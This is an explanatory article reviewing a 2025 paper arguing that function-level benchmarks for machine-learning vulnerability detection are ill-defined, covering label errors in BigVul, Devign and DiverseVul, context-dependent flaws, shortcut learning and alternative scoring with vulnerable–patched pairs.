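# "Top Score on the Wrong Exam": Risse, Liu and Böhme on benchmarks for AI vulnerability detection

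## The paper and the test it criticises

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2025) examines how researchers measure the ability of machine-learning systems to find security flaws in code. In the usual test, a model receives a single function, a named block of code that does one job within a larger program, and must predict whether that function contains a flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme argue that this question is ill-defined because one can rarely answer it from the function's code alone. They add that a program that only counts words can still score high on popular datasets, so a high score is poor evidence that a model detects vulnerabilities.

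The paper exists in two versions. Risse and Böhme (2024) wrote the first, whose literature survey covered only software engineering conferences. Liu joined for the revision, which Risse submitted in April 2025, eight months after the original. The revision has a wider survey, and two people instead of one checked functions by hand. Risse and colleagues presented it at the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) in Trondheim, Norway, on 26 June 2025 and received a distinguished paper award.

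Risse, Liu and Böhme work at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. Böhme leads its software security group and became known for his work on fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. The group built part of LibFuzzer, a tool used in large fuzzing platforms at Google and Microsoft. Risse is a doctoral candidate in the group, and Liu works on program analysis and language models for code.

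### Vulnerabilities, patches and callers

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash the program, read private data or run their own code. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*, each entry has an identifying number, a brief description and references to reports and advisories. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes the entries with more details, such as the type of weakness.

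Risse and colleagues open with one of these, CVE-2021-29599, which concerns the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The function at fault helps split an array of numbers into equal parts by dividing the size of the array by the number of parts, `num_splits`. If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-29599 Detail*, an attacker can craft a model that makes it zero.

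Programmers fix such a flaw by editing the code and saving the edit in the project's history as a commit, which records exactly which lines changed. A commit that fixes a vulnerability is called a patch commit. The CVE Program's *Division by zero in TFLite's implementation of `Split`* (2021) links to TensorFlow's code history, and such links let researchers collect thousands of patch commits.

A function can call another function to do part of its work. The first is the caller, the second is the callee, and the values the caller passes to the callee are arguments. In the TensorFlow case, `num_splits` is an argument that the crashing function receives from a caller whose code is elsewhere.

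### How the datasets get their labels

A classifier learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Nobody has a master list of vulnerable functions, and experts read code slowly, so dataset builders take their labels from patch commits. They find commits that fixed a vulnerability, take every function those commits changed, and label the version from before the change "vulnerable". Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DiverseVul*, describe this as the state-of-the-art approach and list Devign and BigVul among the datasets that use it. The datasets differ mostly in how their builders find the commits and where they get examples of secure functions.

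Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) built the Devign dataset from four large C projects: the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg. They kept commits whose messages contained security-related keywords. A team of four professional security researchers then spent 600 hours sorting the remaining 48,687 commits into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that did not. Functions changed by the first group were labelled vulnerable, and functions changed by the second were labelled secure. Risse and colleagues write that patch commits were identified only by keyword, which leaves out this manual review. However, the reviewers judged only the commits, and each function got its label from the commit that changed it.

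According to Chen and colleagues, BigVul's builders started from CVE entries in the NVD and followed them to the patch commits. For DiverseVul, Chen and colleagues looked at 29 websites that track security issues and chose the two with the most commits, Snyk and Red Hat's Bugzilla. Discussions on such sites sometimes link to the commit that *caused* a flaw. To exclude those commits, the team dropped links from comments with phrases such as "introduced" and manually checked every commit that changed ten or more functions. They labelled the old version of each changed function vulnerable, and they labelled the new version and every untouched function in the same files secure.

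| Dataset | Source of patch commits | Projects | Functions labelled vulnerable | Share of all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (released part) | Keywords, then manual review | 2 | 11,888 | 47.9% |
| BigVul | CVE entries | 348 | 11,823 | 4.5% |
| DiverseVul | Two issue-tracking sites | 797 | 18,945 | 5.4% |

The counts come from Chen and colleagues and the shares from Risse and colleagues. For Devign the two differ slightly because Chen and colleagues count 26,037 functions in all, which makes the share 45.7%, but this does not affect what follows. The gap between Devign and the other two datasets does matter. Zhou and colleagues drew Devign's secure examples from a roughly equal number of harmless commits, whereas the other two took theirs from repaired files, which usually contain many functions that needed no repair.

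### Training and scoring a classifier

Zhou and colleagues put the task in a compact form. Each example is a pair (*c*, *y*), where *c* is the source code of one function and *y* is 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. The aim is a rule *f* that takes the code and returns the label. Training means adjusting the numbers inside *f* to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ L(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λω(*f*)

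Here L is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label, ω penalises *f* for fitting the examples too closely, and λ sets the weight of ω relative to L. This is function-level classification, meaning that the only input is the function.

Researchers then score the classifier on functions it did not see in training. Chen and colleagues, for example, split their data at random, with 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. The labels in all three parts come from the same method, so if it produces wrong labels, researchers both train and test the classifier on them.

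Accuracy, the share of answers that match the label, is nearly useless as a score on BigVul. Since 95.5% of the functions are labelled "secure", a program that always answers "secure" is 95.5% accurate.

Real models come close to labelling every function secure. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on a small dataset and tested it on a large mixed one in which about 8% of functions were vulnerable. Its accuracy was 91.7%, but it found fewer than 5% of the vulnerable functions. Labelling every function secure would have been slightly more accurate, at about 92%.

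Two other measures look only at the vulnerable class. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are right. Recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that it flags. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging only the few cases it is surest of or, when flaws are rare, by catching most of them while constantly raising false alarms. The best model that Chen and colleagues tried, NatGen, had a precision of 51.8% and a recall of 43.3%, for an F1 of 47.2%. RoBERTa's F1 in the run above was 8.5%, although its accuracy differed from NatGen's by less than one percentage point.

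F1 also has a weakness: it depends heavily on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. A program that always answers "vulnerable" has perfect recall, and its precision equals that share. Its F1 would be about 0.09 on BigVul but about 0.65 on Devign, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable. An F1 of 0.65 would therefore be impressive on BigVul, but a program can reach it on Devign without analysing any code.

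Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect. Their model had an F1 of 73% on test data from all four projects. They then resampled the data so that only 10% of the functions were vulnerable, which they considered closer to industrial practice. F1 fell to 27%, while accuracy rose from 72% to 76%. Risse and colleagues use F1 as their main measure and report accuracy only for Devign.

### How common the test is

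To find out how common the flawed way of testing is, Risse and colleagues surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 in 12 leading venues: four software engineering conferences, four security conferences and four journals. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found more than 2,500 candidates. One author read the titles and kept 109, then read the abstracts, and the full texts where necessary, and kept 81. The other 28 dealt with a different subject or used no machine learning.

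Of the 81 papers, 71 (88%) use function-level classification. Fifteen work with single lines or statements, which are smaller still. Thirteen work with what programmers call inter-procedural slices, meaning the statements, collected from several functions, that affect one particular computation. Only a handful take in whole files, programs or repositories. A paper can fall into more than one of these groups, and the paper-by-paper list by Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025), in *Supplemental Material for "Top Score on the Wrong Exam"*, shows that 11 of the function-level papers also try a larger unit. (A count of that list gives 70 function-level papers, one fewer than the published total.)

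Risse and colleagues also see a rising trend, from 57% of papers in 2021 to 95% in 2024. The evidence for this trend is weaker than for the overall level, because the supplement has only seven qualifying papers for 2021, against 39 for 2024, and the 100% they report for 2020 comes from a single paper.

One person did all the filtering, which is a weakness because no second reader checked which papers belonged in the survey. This probably does not change the overall finding. The supplement names the 28 rejected papers, so anyone can review those decisions. Even if all 28 had belonged in the survey and none had used function-level classification, the share of papers using it would still be 65%. The first cut, from 2,500 titles to 109, is harder to check. The survey also covered no machine-learning conferences, so the figure describes research in software engineering and security, not all academic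 work on the problem.

In the 2024 version, Risse and Böhme found 22 papers, all from software engineering conferences, and every one used function-level classification. A wider search for the revision reduced the claim from "every paper" to nine in ten.

The surveyed papers also concentrate on a few datasets. BigVul and Devign each appear in 36 of the 81 papers and a third dataset, ReVeal, in 22; 53 papers use at least one of the three. ReVeal's builders took their patches from the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system and labelled functions by the same rule. Risse and colleagues wanted to trace individual functions back to the patches behind their labels, but could not do this for ReVeal because its builders had published neither the patch commits nor the CVE numbers. They used DiverseVul instead, a newer dataset that was spreading through unpublished papers and had been cited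 more than 100 times in 2024 alone.

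## Whether a function's own code can show that it is vulnerable

Risse and colleagues build their case against function-level classification in four steps:

1. The real flaws in the popular datasets depend on context, meaning everything outside a function that affects what it does: its callers, the functions it calls, type declarations, global settings and the machine it runs on.
2. Most functions labelled secure would be vulnerable in some other context.
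3. So a function's code does not determine its label.
4. So a task that asks for the label and supplies only the code is ill-defined.

People can check steps 1 and 2 by reading code, and steps 3 and 4 are inferred from them. As before, *c* is the code and *y* is its label. If the label also depends on the context *k*, then *y* = *g*(*c*, *k*). If the same code has different labels in two contexts, no rule *f*(*c*) can be right in both.

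The TensorFlow flaw CVE-2021-29599, the crash when `num_splits` is zero, shows how this happens. Nothing in the function that crashes rules out zero, but if every caller rejected zero before calling it, the crash could never happen. Someone who reads only this function can see that a zero would crash it, but not whether a zero can ever reach it.

The problem is familiar in static analysis, the search for bugs without running the code. Researchers there distinguish manifest bugs, which a tool can report without assuming anything about the callers, from latent bugs, which appear only when the function is called under certain conditions. Nobody had measured how many flaws in the machine-learning datasets a reader could confirm from the function alone.

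### How many "vulnerable" labels are right

To measure this, Risse and colleagues first had to exclude functions wrongly labelled vulnerable. They randomly sampled 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, for a total of 300 functions from 80 projects. Two authors independently read the patch commit behind each function and, where one existed, the CVE report. Each had 15 minutes per function to decide whether the function was the source of a vulnerability. They discussed every disagreement and recorded "no decision" only when both ran out of time. The work took more than 150 hours.

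| Verdict on 100 functions labelled vulnerable | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really vulnerable | 39 | 47 | 65 |
| Not vulnerable: the commit fixed no vulnerability | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Not vulnerable: changed to fit a repair elsewhere | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Not vulnerable: unrelated edit | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| No decision | 0 | 3 | 0 |

About half of the labels were wrong, most often because the repair was to a different function. For instance, to fix a function that writes past the end of a buffer, programmers may give it an extra argument for the buffer's size. They must then edit every caller, and each caller is labeled "vulnerable" too. Unrelated edits, such as changes to comments and spacing, also lead to wrong labels. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a case from the compression library zstd, where the fix for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions. In three of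 them it only added lines that log debugging messages, but BigVul labels all four vulnerable.

The authors blame Devign's keyword search for the 27 functions that came from the wrong commits. However, Devign's manual reviewers must also have accepted commits that the two later readers rejected. Such judgements are hard even with the patch in view. The two readers agreed on 82% of the 300 functions before discussion, which is a Cohen's kappa of 0.64. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

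κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An earlier audit, *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), found fewer errors. Risse and colleagues report that Croft's team judged at least 20% of Devign's labels and 45.7% of BigVul's to be wrong, compared with 50% and 61% in the newer study. They suggest that Croft's team also checked "secure" labels, which are more often right, and accepted the label "vulnerable" for a function that merely calls a vulnerable one.

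Only the more lenient rule can explain the gap on BigVul. Zhang and Chen matched the two samples and found that all 70 BigVul functions in Croft's audit are among the 100 that Risse's team read, all labelled vulnerable. BigVul has more than 10,000 such functions, so this overlap cannot be a coincidence, and the two samples probably share an origin. The audits are therefore not independent samples of BigVul. The teams agreed on 77% of the 70 shared functions.

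Zhang and Chen tested labels by running the code. They had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.0, rebuild the vulnerable and repaired versions of each program, search for an input that triggers the flaw, and check that the labelled function caused the fault. The agent confirmed 40% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels, rejected 43% and could not decide on the rest. For DiverseVul, it confirmed 56%, rejected 11% and could not decide on a third. The confirmed shares are fairly close to the manual counts of 39 in 100 for BigVul and 65 in 100 for DiverseVul.

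The agent and Risse's team agreed less closely on individual functions. They reached the same verdict on 77% of the 92 BigVul functions that both had decided, about as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent found a defect in a function that Risse's team had cleared. Zhang and Chen's standard is broader on this point because they count any defect that the labelled function causes, even if it is not the one in the CVE report and no attacker can reach it.

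### Why all 151 real flaws depended on context

The two readers then judged that no one could establish any of the 151 real flaws from the function's code alone.

| What the flaw depends on | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functions it calls | 73 | A driver copies data into a buffer, and another function determines how much (CVE-2019-14816) |
| Arguments | 64 | The program crashes if a caller passes a null pointer, one that points to nothing (CVE-2013-6800) |
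| Global settings | 9 | A build setting decides whether the program uses an array that may be too small (CVE-2014-8158) |
| Type declarations | 3 | The size of a menu item, declared elsewhere, decides whether a calculation overflows (CVE-2013-0892) |
| The machine | 2 | The flaw may need a particular file to exist on the user's system |

Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 151 real flaws were provable from the function alone. If a share *p* of real flaws were provable this way, the probability of finding none among 151 would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵¹, which is below 5% when *p* is above 2%. The bound is looser for a single dataset. For example, BigVul's 39 flaws are compatible with a share of up to 7%.

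Errors of judgement are a bigger worry than sampling error. In the 2024 version, Risse and Böhme had one main reader and a second who checked 200 of the 300 functions. They found 152 real flaws, all context-dependent. A fuller second reading barely changed this result, but the same group applied the same definition both times.

The agreement figure for the context labels is also less informative than it looks. Risse and colleagues report that the readers agreed on 98% of all functions, with a kappa of 0.96. If nearly all of the 151 flaws receive the same label, chance would produce about 98% agreement, and kappa would be around zero. At 98% agreement, a kappa of 0.96 requires two categories of similar size. Risse and colleagues probably computed kappa over all 300 functions and put the 149 without a confirmed flaw in the other category. Agreement on those was automatic because the readers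 had already settled them.

On that assumption, the readers disagreed about the need for context on about six of the 151 flaws and still agreed on about 96%. In each of those disagreements, one reader at first thought the function's code was enough to show the flaw. Even if that reader was right every time, the code alone would be enough for only 4% of the flaws.

The strict definition of context-dependence matters most for interpreting the result of zero out of 151. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a typical flaw with a short function that copies data into a 64-byte buffer without checking the length. The length comes from another function, `read_len`, and the copy would be safe if `read_len` never returned more than 64. Only a comment in the code indicates that an attacker controls the length, so even this textbook overflow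 depends on context by the strict standard. The result therefore means that none of the 151 functions could be proven vulnerable from its own code, though many may still have looked suspicious.

When programmers could fix a flaw in either the caller or the callee, the readers always counted the callee as the vulnerable function. This raises the number of flaws that depend on arguments, but it probably does not raise the total number that depend on code outside the function, because identifying the flaw in the caller would require seeing the callee. For example, passing zero to a function looks safe unless one knows that the function divides by it.

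The code in all three datasets is mostly C, in which a function often receives a memory address without any record of how much data is stored there. Risse, Liu and Böhme acknowledge that other languages may give different results. For example, a web function that takes text from a request and inserts it directly into a database command might contain nearly all the evidence of its flaw.

### Whether an invented context proves much

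To test the claim about secure functions, Risse and colleagues took 30 functions labelled secure from each of the three datasets and tried to think of a reasonable context in which each function would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82 of the 90. One of these, `HTTP_Clone` from the web cache Varnish, copies fields from one record to another and has no known flaw. The researchers wrote a small program that passes it a null pointer in place of the source record, and the program crashes.

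This is weak evidence. Almost any C function that uses a pointer crashes when the pointer is null, and most programmers would blame the program that passed the null pointer. The example also involves no attacker, since this program crashes every time it runs. The test shows that a harmful context is conceivable for most functions, but not that such contexts are common in real software.

"Top Score on the Wrong Exam" does not need the invented contexts to show that a function's code can fail to determine its label. Each of the 151 flawed functions would be harmless if the code around it were different, so each already has two contexts in which its label should differ. Programmers create such pairs in real projects whenever they fix a flaw by adding a check to the caller. The called function's code stays the same, but the function is vulnerable before the fix and safe afterwards.

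The claim that more than 90% of functions in these datasets are undecidable on their own depends on the invented contexts. About 95% of the functions in BigVul and DiverseVul are labeled "secure", so for those two datasets the claim rests almost entirely on the 82-of-90 result.

Identical functions with opposite labels might seem like better evidence. Zhang and Chen compared functions in BigVul, PrimeVul (a newer dataset with stricter labelling rules) and DiverseVul, ignoring comments and spacing. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.5%) are also labelled "not vulnerable". A classifier given only the function cannot match both labels.

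But most of these conflicts are between datasets with different labelling rules, so they need not reflect a real difference in context. In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) also found conflicts within their own dataset, VulSpot. They typically trace those conflicts to fixes that programmers later reversed, or to unrepaired copies of vulnerable functions.

### From "cannot decide" to "ill-defined"

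A different objection applies to the last step of the argument, which is that a function may contain some information about its label even if it doesn't contain enough to settle it. A doctor can use age and blood pressure to estimate the risk of a heart attack without knowing who will have one. Similarly, a function that divides by an unchecked argument is more likely to be vulnerable than one that adds two constants. A classifier could learn these probabilities, and a 2026 experiment covered in the next section found that function code does carry some signal.

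The classifier would estimate P(*y* = 1 | *c*), the probability that a function with code *c* is vulnerable, averaged over the contexts in which such code occurs. This task is well defined, and the estimates could help a security team decide which functions to review first. It is therefore too strong to call every prediction from a single function "ill-defined".

"Top Score on the Wrong Exam" fairly describes the test as researchers use it. They ask the model for a yes or no, mark the answer against a label that depends on information the model never received, and treat the score as a measure of its ability to detect vulnerabilities. Even a model that perfectly estimated the odds that a function is vulnerable would get many answers wrong. A near-perfect score would therefore suggest that the model had relied on something other than the flaw.

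### Why other estimates are lower

Several published figures measure something other than whether all real flaws depend on context, though they seem to contradict that claim. Nong and colleagues write that for roughly one CVE in six in one large dataset, the code supplied is not enough to recover the label reliably. This figure comes from *MONO* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which language-model agents looked for the root causes of 5,573 CVEs in the MegaVul dataset. The agents started from the patch and could request more of the project's code, including callers and callees, for up to eight rounds.

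The agents failed on 1,106 CVEs, or 19.85%. Gao's team read 100 of these failures and judged that 84 were undecidable, because the code showed no clear sign of the flaw. Applying that 84% to all the failures implies that about one in six CVEs (16.7%) remained undecidable after the agents had searched the project for context. In CVE-2019-14837, for example, the patch stopped a program from giving service accounts a placeholder email address. The old code ran as written but broke an unwritten rule. Such cases suggest that some labels can't be decided even with the whole repository.

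Gao and colleagues provide a better comparison in the 4,467 CVEs that the agents did explain, of which 493 (11%) had a root cause entirely inside the patched function. At that rate, a sample of 151 flaws would contain about 17 such cases, so chance cannot explain why Risse's team found none.

The results probably differ because the two teams used different criteria. Gao's team asked where the cause lay, and its agents had already seen the patch. Risse's team asked whether the function's code alone was enough to establish the flaw. The cause of the TensorFlow crash, a missing check for zero, arguably lies inside the function, even though the callers determine whether the crash can happen. The 11% is also approximate, since experts accepted 42 of the 50 agent explanations they checked. If it is roughly right, nearly nine in ten of the explained flaws still involve code outside the function.

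Risse and colleagues cite a narrower measure by Li and colleagues, who found that the patch and the point where the flaw takes effect were in different functions for about a quarter of vulnerabilities. Even when both are in the same function, its code may not be enough to prove the vulnerability, because a crash there can depend on what the function's callers pass.

### Why better labels do not supply the missing context

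Newer datasets have fewer wrong labels, but correcting labels does not supply missing context. A reader who sees only TensorFlow's function cannot tell whether it is vulnerable, even though its label is correct.

In the zstd case, a reliable label required evidence from outside the labelled function: a caller, an input and a buffer size. To confirm the one real flaw among the four functions, the agent that Zhang and Chen used built the whole library and called its public compression function with a specially shaped input and an output buffer that was too small. The program wrote one byte past the end of the buffer. Zhang and Chen publish this evidence, but the detectors they go on to test still work from the function's code.

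Correct labels do make the scores more accurate. Zhang and Chen trained CodeT5, a language model for code, on BigVul's original labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.88. When they corrected the test labels without retraining the model, F1 fell to 0.61. When they left out the functions whose labels the agent had rejected, F1 was 0.82, so those functions accounted for most of the drop. Security patches had changed these functions even though the flaw was not in them, and the model flagged many of them because it had been trained on labels that marked such functions as vulnerable. After retraining on corrected labels, it scored 0.70. That score better reflects how well the model's answers match the truth, but it does not show how a model could establish that a function is flawed when the function's code alone does not settle the question.

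Ouchebara and Dupont's VulSpot dataset covers more than 500,000 functions in 21 languages. They grade each "vulnerable" label by how strongly the records link the function to the CVE. A label gets a high grade if the patch changed only that function or the CVE description names it, and 81% of the C and C++ labels do. They also write that models often fail because the necessary information is outside the function, so VulSpot lists each function's callees, types, macros and global variables, and includes the code of any callee defined in the same file.

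VulSpot adds some of the context that the original datasets leave out, but not the callers. In the sample that Risse and colleagues read, 64 of the 151 real flaws depended on the arguments that callers pass, as the TensorFlow crash does. For those flaws, a model given all of VulSpot's added context would still lack the information that determines whether the function is vulnerable.

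## How a model can score high without finding vulnerabilities

A classifier can match a dataset's labels by learning a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that correlates with the label in that dataset but has nothing to do with the flaw. Suppose most of the functions labelled vulnerable come from one project, whose programmers begin every function name with the same prefix. A classifier that checks only for the prefix would do well on test functions from the same dataset but would be useless on code from other projects.

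### Harmless edits and patched functions

Before they turned to context, Risse and Böhme looked for signs of shortcuts in six language models for code (*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, 2023, presented at USENIX Security 2024). They reasoned that a detector should keep its answer when an edit leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and change it when an edit removes the flaw.

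For the first check, they wrote 11 kinds of harmless edit, such as renaming a function, adding a comment or inserting code that never runs. When they applied these edits to Devign's test functions, average accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points from 65.7%. Renaming lowered accuracy by about a point or less, but adding a function that does nothing, and a call to it, lowered one model's accuracy by 18 points. Training on the same kind of edit recovered 69% of the average loss. Training on a different kind increased the loss slightly, to 3.2 points, so the models had learned to ignore the kind of edit they were trained on rather than irrelevant edits in general.

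The models lost only 2.5 points on average. Always answering "secure" would give an accuracy of about 54% on this dataset, so the models kept most of their lead over that baseline.

The second check had a much larger effect. Risse and Böhme took the flawed functions in Devign and added the repaired version of each from its project's history. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has 26,200 functions, half flawed and half patched. The six models, trained on Devign as usual, had accuracies between 63% and 69% on the standard test. On VulnPatchPairs their accuracies ranged from 29% to 53% and averaged 43%, with the best model 2.7 points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

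An average below 50% is odd because a model that gives both versions of a function the same answer is right exactly half the time. A model can score lower only if it clears the flawed version and flags the patched one more often than it does the reverse. Several of the models therefore reacted to the patch, but in the wrong direction.

Wrong labels also limit what this test can show. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of Devign's "vulnerable" functions and judged 68 to be vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 from VulnPatchPairs by a stricter standard and accepted 36%. If both functions in a pair are harmless, a perfect detector clears both and is marked wrong on one. Its accuracy would be 84% if the first estimate is right and 68% if the second is. Label noise therefore explains part of the gap between the models and a perfect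 score, but it cannot bring a model's accuracy below 50%.

### What a classifier can do with word counts

Risse and colleagues later tested how well a classifier could score without seeing the code's structure. For each function, they gave it only the number of times each word appeared. These counts leave out the order of the words, which often affects whether code is safe. For example, a program may use a block of memory and then free it, but freeing the block before using it creates a flaw called use-after-free, even though both versions can contain exactly the same words.

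The classifier used gradient boosting, a standard method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a MacBook Pro. Risse and colleagues compared its F1 with the best scores they found in published papers. For reference, the table also includes scores, calculated from figures given earlier, for a program that always answers "vulnerable" and for a perfect detector that flags every real flaw and nothing else.

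| F1 on | Always "vulnerable" | Word counts | Best published | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The last column is below 1 because many labels are wrong. On BigVul, a perfect detector would flag only the 39% of "vulnerable" functions that the hand check confirmed, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.39 and an F1 of 0.56. (This assumes that the "secure" labels are right.)

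On BigVul, both the word counter and the best published model score far above what a perfect vulnerability detector could, so they must be matching wrong labels as well as right ones. Even if every label that Zhang and Chen's agent left undecided were correct, a perfect detector would score only about 0.73.

Models may score high partly because test data repeats training data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data. Random splitting also puts functions from the same commit, which tend to share vocabulary, into both the training and test sets.

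Results on Devign are harder to interpret, because the word counter has a lower F1 than a program that always answers "vulnerable". Accuracy is more informative there. Always answering "secure" gives 52% accuracy, while the word counter reached 63% and the best published model 68%. The word counter therefore achieved about 70% of the best model's gain over always answering "secure".

DiverseVul does not fit the pattern. The word counter did barely better than always answering "vulnerable", while CodeT5 scored 0.48. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may contain fewer usable shortcuts, but say their result is not conclusive. CodeT5 may have found a subtler shortcut or learned something real about risky code.

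The paper is inconsistent about whether its experiment shows that leading models rely on shortcuts. In the results section, Risse and colleagues write that they "did not prove" this, but in the discussion they call shortcuts "the only plausible explanation" for the models' good performance. The first statement describes the experiment correctly, since different classifiers may use different shortcuts. The second is convincing for BigVul, where the scores are too high to have come from real flaws, but it goes too far for DiverseVul, where a model could in principle reach 0.48 by estimating which functions are risky.

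Word counts may also capture some fair evidence of risk, since a function that copies memory many times is probably more likely to contain an overflow than one that never does.

### Simple code metrics against language models

Better data removes most of the high scores. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging four older datasets, deleting duplicates and keeping a "vulnerable" label only if the patch changed no other function or the NVD description pointed to the function. They trained on older commits and tested on newer ones. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code, had an F1 of 0.68 when trained and tested on BigVul. The same trained model had an F1 of 0.03 on PrimeVul, and retraining on PrimeVul raised it to only 0.18. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the drop.

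Simple features still predict vulnerabilities about as well as language models do on this cleaner dataset. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, described each function with 23 numbers, such as how many loops, local variables and pointer operations it contains. A classifier given only these numbers reached an F1 of 0.203. The best of five language models trained for the task, UniXcoder, reached 0.207, a difference well within the noise. Using the number of local variables alone gave more than 90% of the metrics classifier's score. GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, scored 0.053, close to the 0.044 of random guessing.

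Equal scores do not show that the language models use the same information, so Weissberg and colleagues tried a causal test. They took earlier and later versions of each function from the project's history. For each edit they measured the change in the model's output, Δ*y*, and the change in the 23 metrics. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the first from the second, giving a prediction Δ*s*, and calculated

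R² = 1 − Σ(Δ*y* − Δ*s*)² / Σ(Δ*y* − mean Δ*y*)²

R² is the share of the variation in the model's output changes that the metrics account for. It was 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT and 0.25 for LineVul, all of which have about 125 million parameters. It was close to zero for the two models with 7 billion parameters, StarCoder2 and CodeGen 2.5.

This test doesn't fully justify the word "causal", because a real edit that adds a loop also changes what the program does. A model that reacts to the new behaviour would therefore seem to react to the loop count. Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden variables could inflate the result. The figures are still consistent with the three smaller models relying on code size and complexity.

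The near-zero result for the larger models could mean that they analyse the code more deeply or that they use simple features outside the list of 23. Weissberg and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because deeper analysis should have produced better scores. But deeper analysis may not raise scores on this test, because a model that sees only a single function often lacks the facts it would need. They make this point themselves, citing Risse's team, when they say that the metrics may look good partly because the test leaves out context that would help a stronger model.

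Researchers seldom discuss the problem in their own papers. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, and found at least one in every paper. They judged that shortcuts were present, partly present or likely in 22 papers (31%), only two of which discussed them. They rated 17 of the 22 only "likely", so the 31% is an estimate. Risse is joint first author, so the review is not an independent check on his earlier work.

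Their list also includes leakage of test data into training. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately leaked 20% of the test data, F1 on vulnerability detection rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

### The paired test and the flag rate

Ding and colleagues also turned the comparison of vulnerable and patched functions into a regular test, in which a model earns credit only if it flags the vulnerable function and clears its patched version. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, so a project's naming style or a function's general complexity does little to help a model tell them apart. The pair-correct score is the share of pairs on which a model gets both answers right. A model can also flag both versions, clear both, or flag only the patched one. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 got 2.3% of pairs right and cleared both versions in 88%.

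Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 did no better than guessing. What guessing would score, however, depends on how often the guesser answers "vulnerable". Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, worked this out with a null model, an imaginary detector that ignores the code and flags every function with the same probability *p*. This probability is its flag rate. It flags the vulnerable version with probability *p* and clears the patched one with probability 1 − *p*, so

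pair-correct = *p*(1 − *p*)

Half of all functions in the test are vulnerable, so half of its alarms are right. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is *p*, which gives

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*)

At *p* = 0.5, F1 is 0.50 and pair-correct is 0.25. At *p* = 0.9, F1 rises to 0.64 and pair-correct falls to 0.09. F1 makes the second version look clearly better, although neither version can tell vulnerable code from safe code.

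The null model also reverses pairs as often as it gets them right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from pair-correct to get the net score, which is zero for any model that guesses this way. They tested seven models with the same prompt on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Five of them appear below, with the null model for comparison.

| Model | F1 | Pair-correct | Flagged both | Reversed | Net score |
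|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, *p* = 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.090 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.672 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 0.092 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.667 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.037 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.628 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.019 | 0.158 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.608 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.112 | 0.095 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 but a lower pair-correct score than Claude Opus 4.8. Even a program that flags everything would have an F1 of 0.667. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with pair-correct.

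Still, GPT-5.2 did better than guessing. It got 111 pairs right and reversed 19, whereas the null model would get about 90 right and reverse about 90. Pair-correct can also mislead. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beats Claude Opus 4.8 on that measure but reverses six times as many pairs and has a lower net score.

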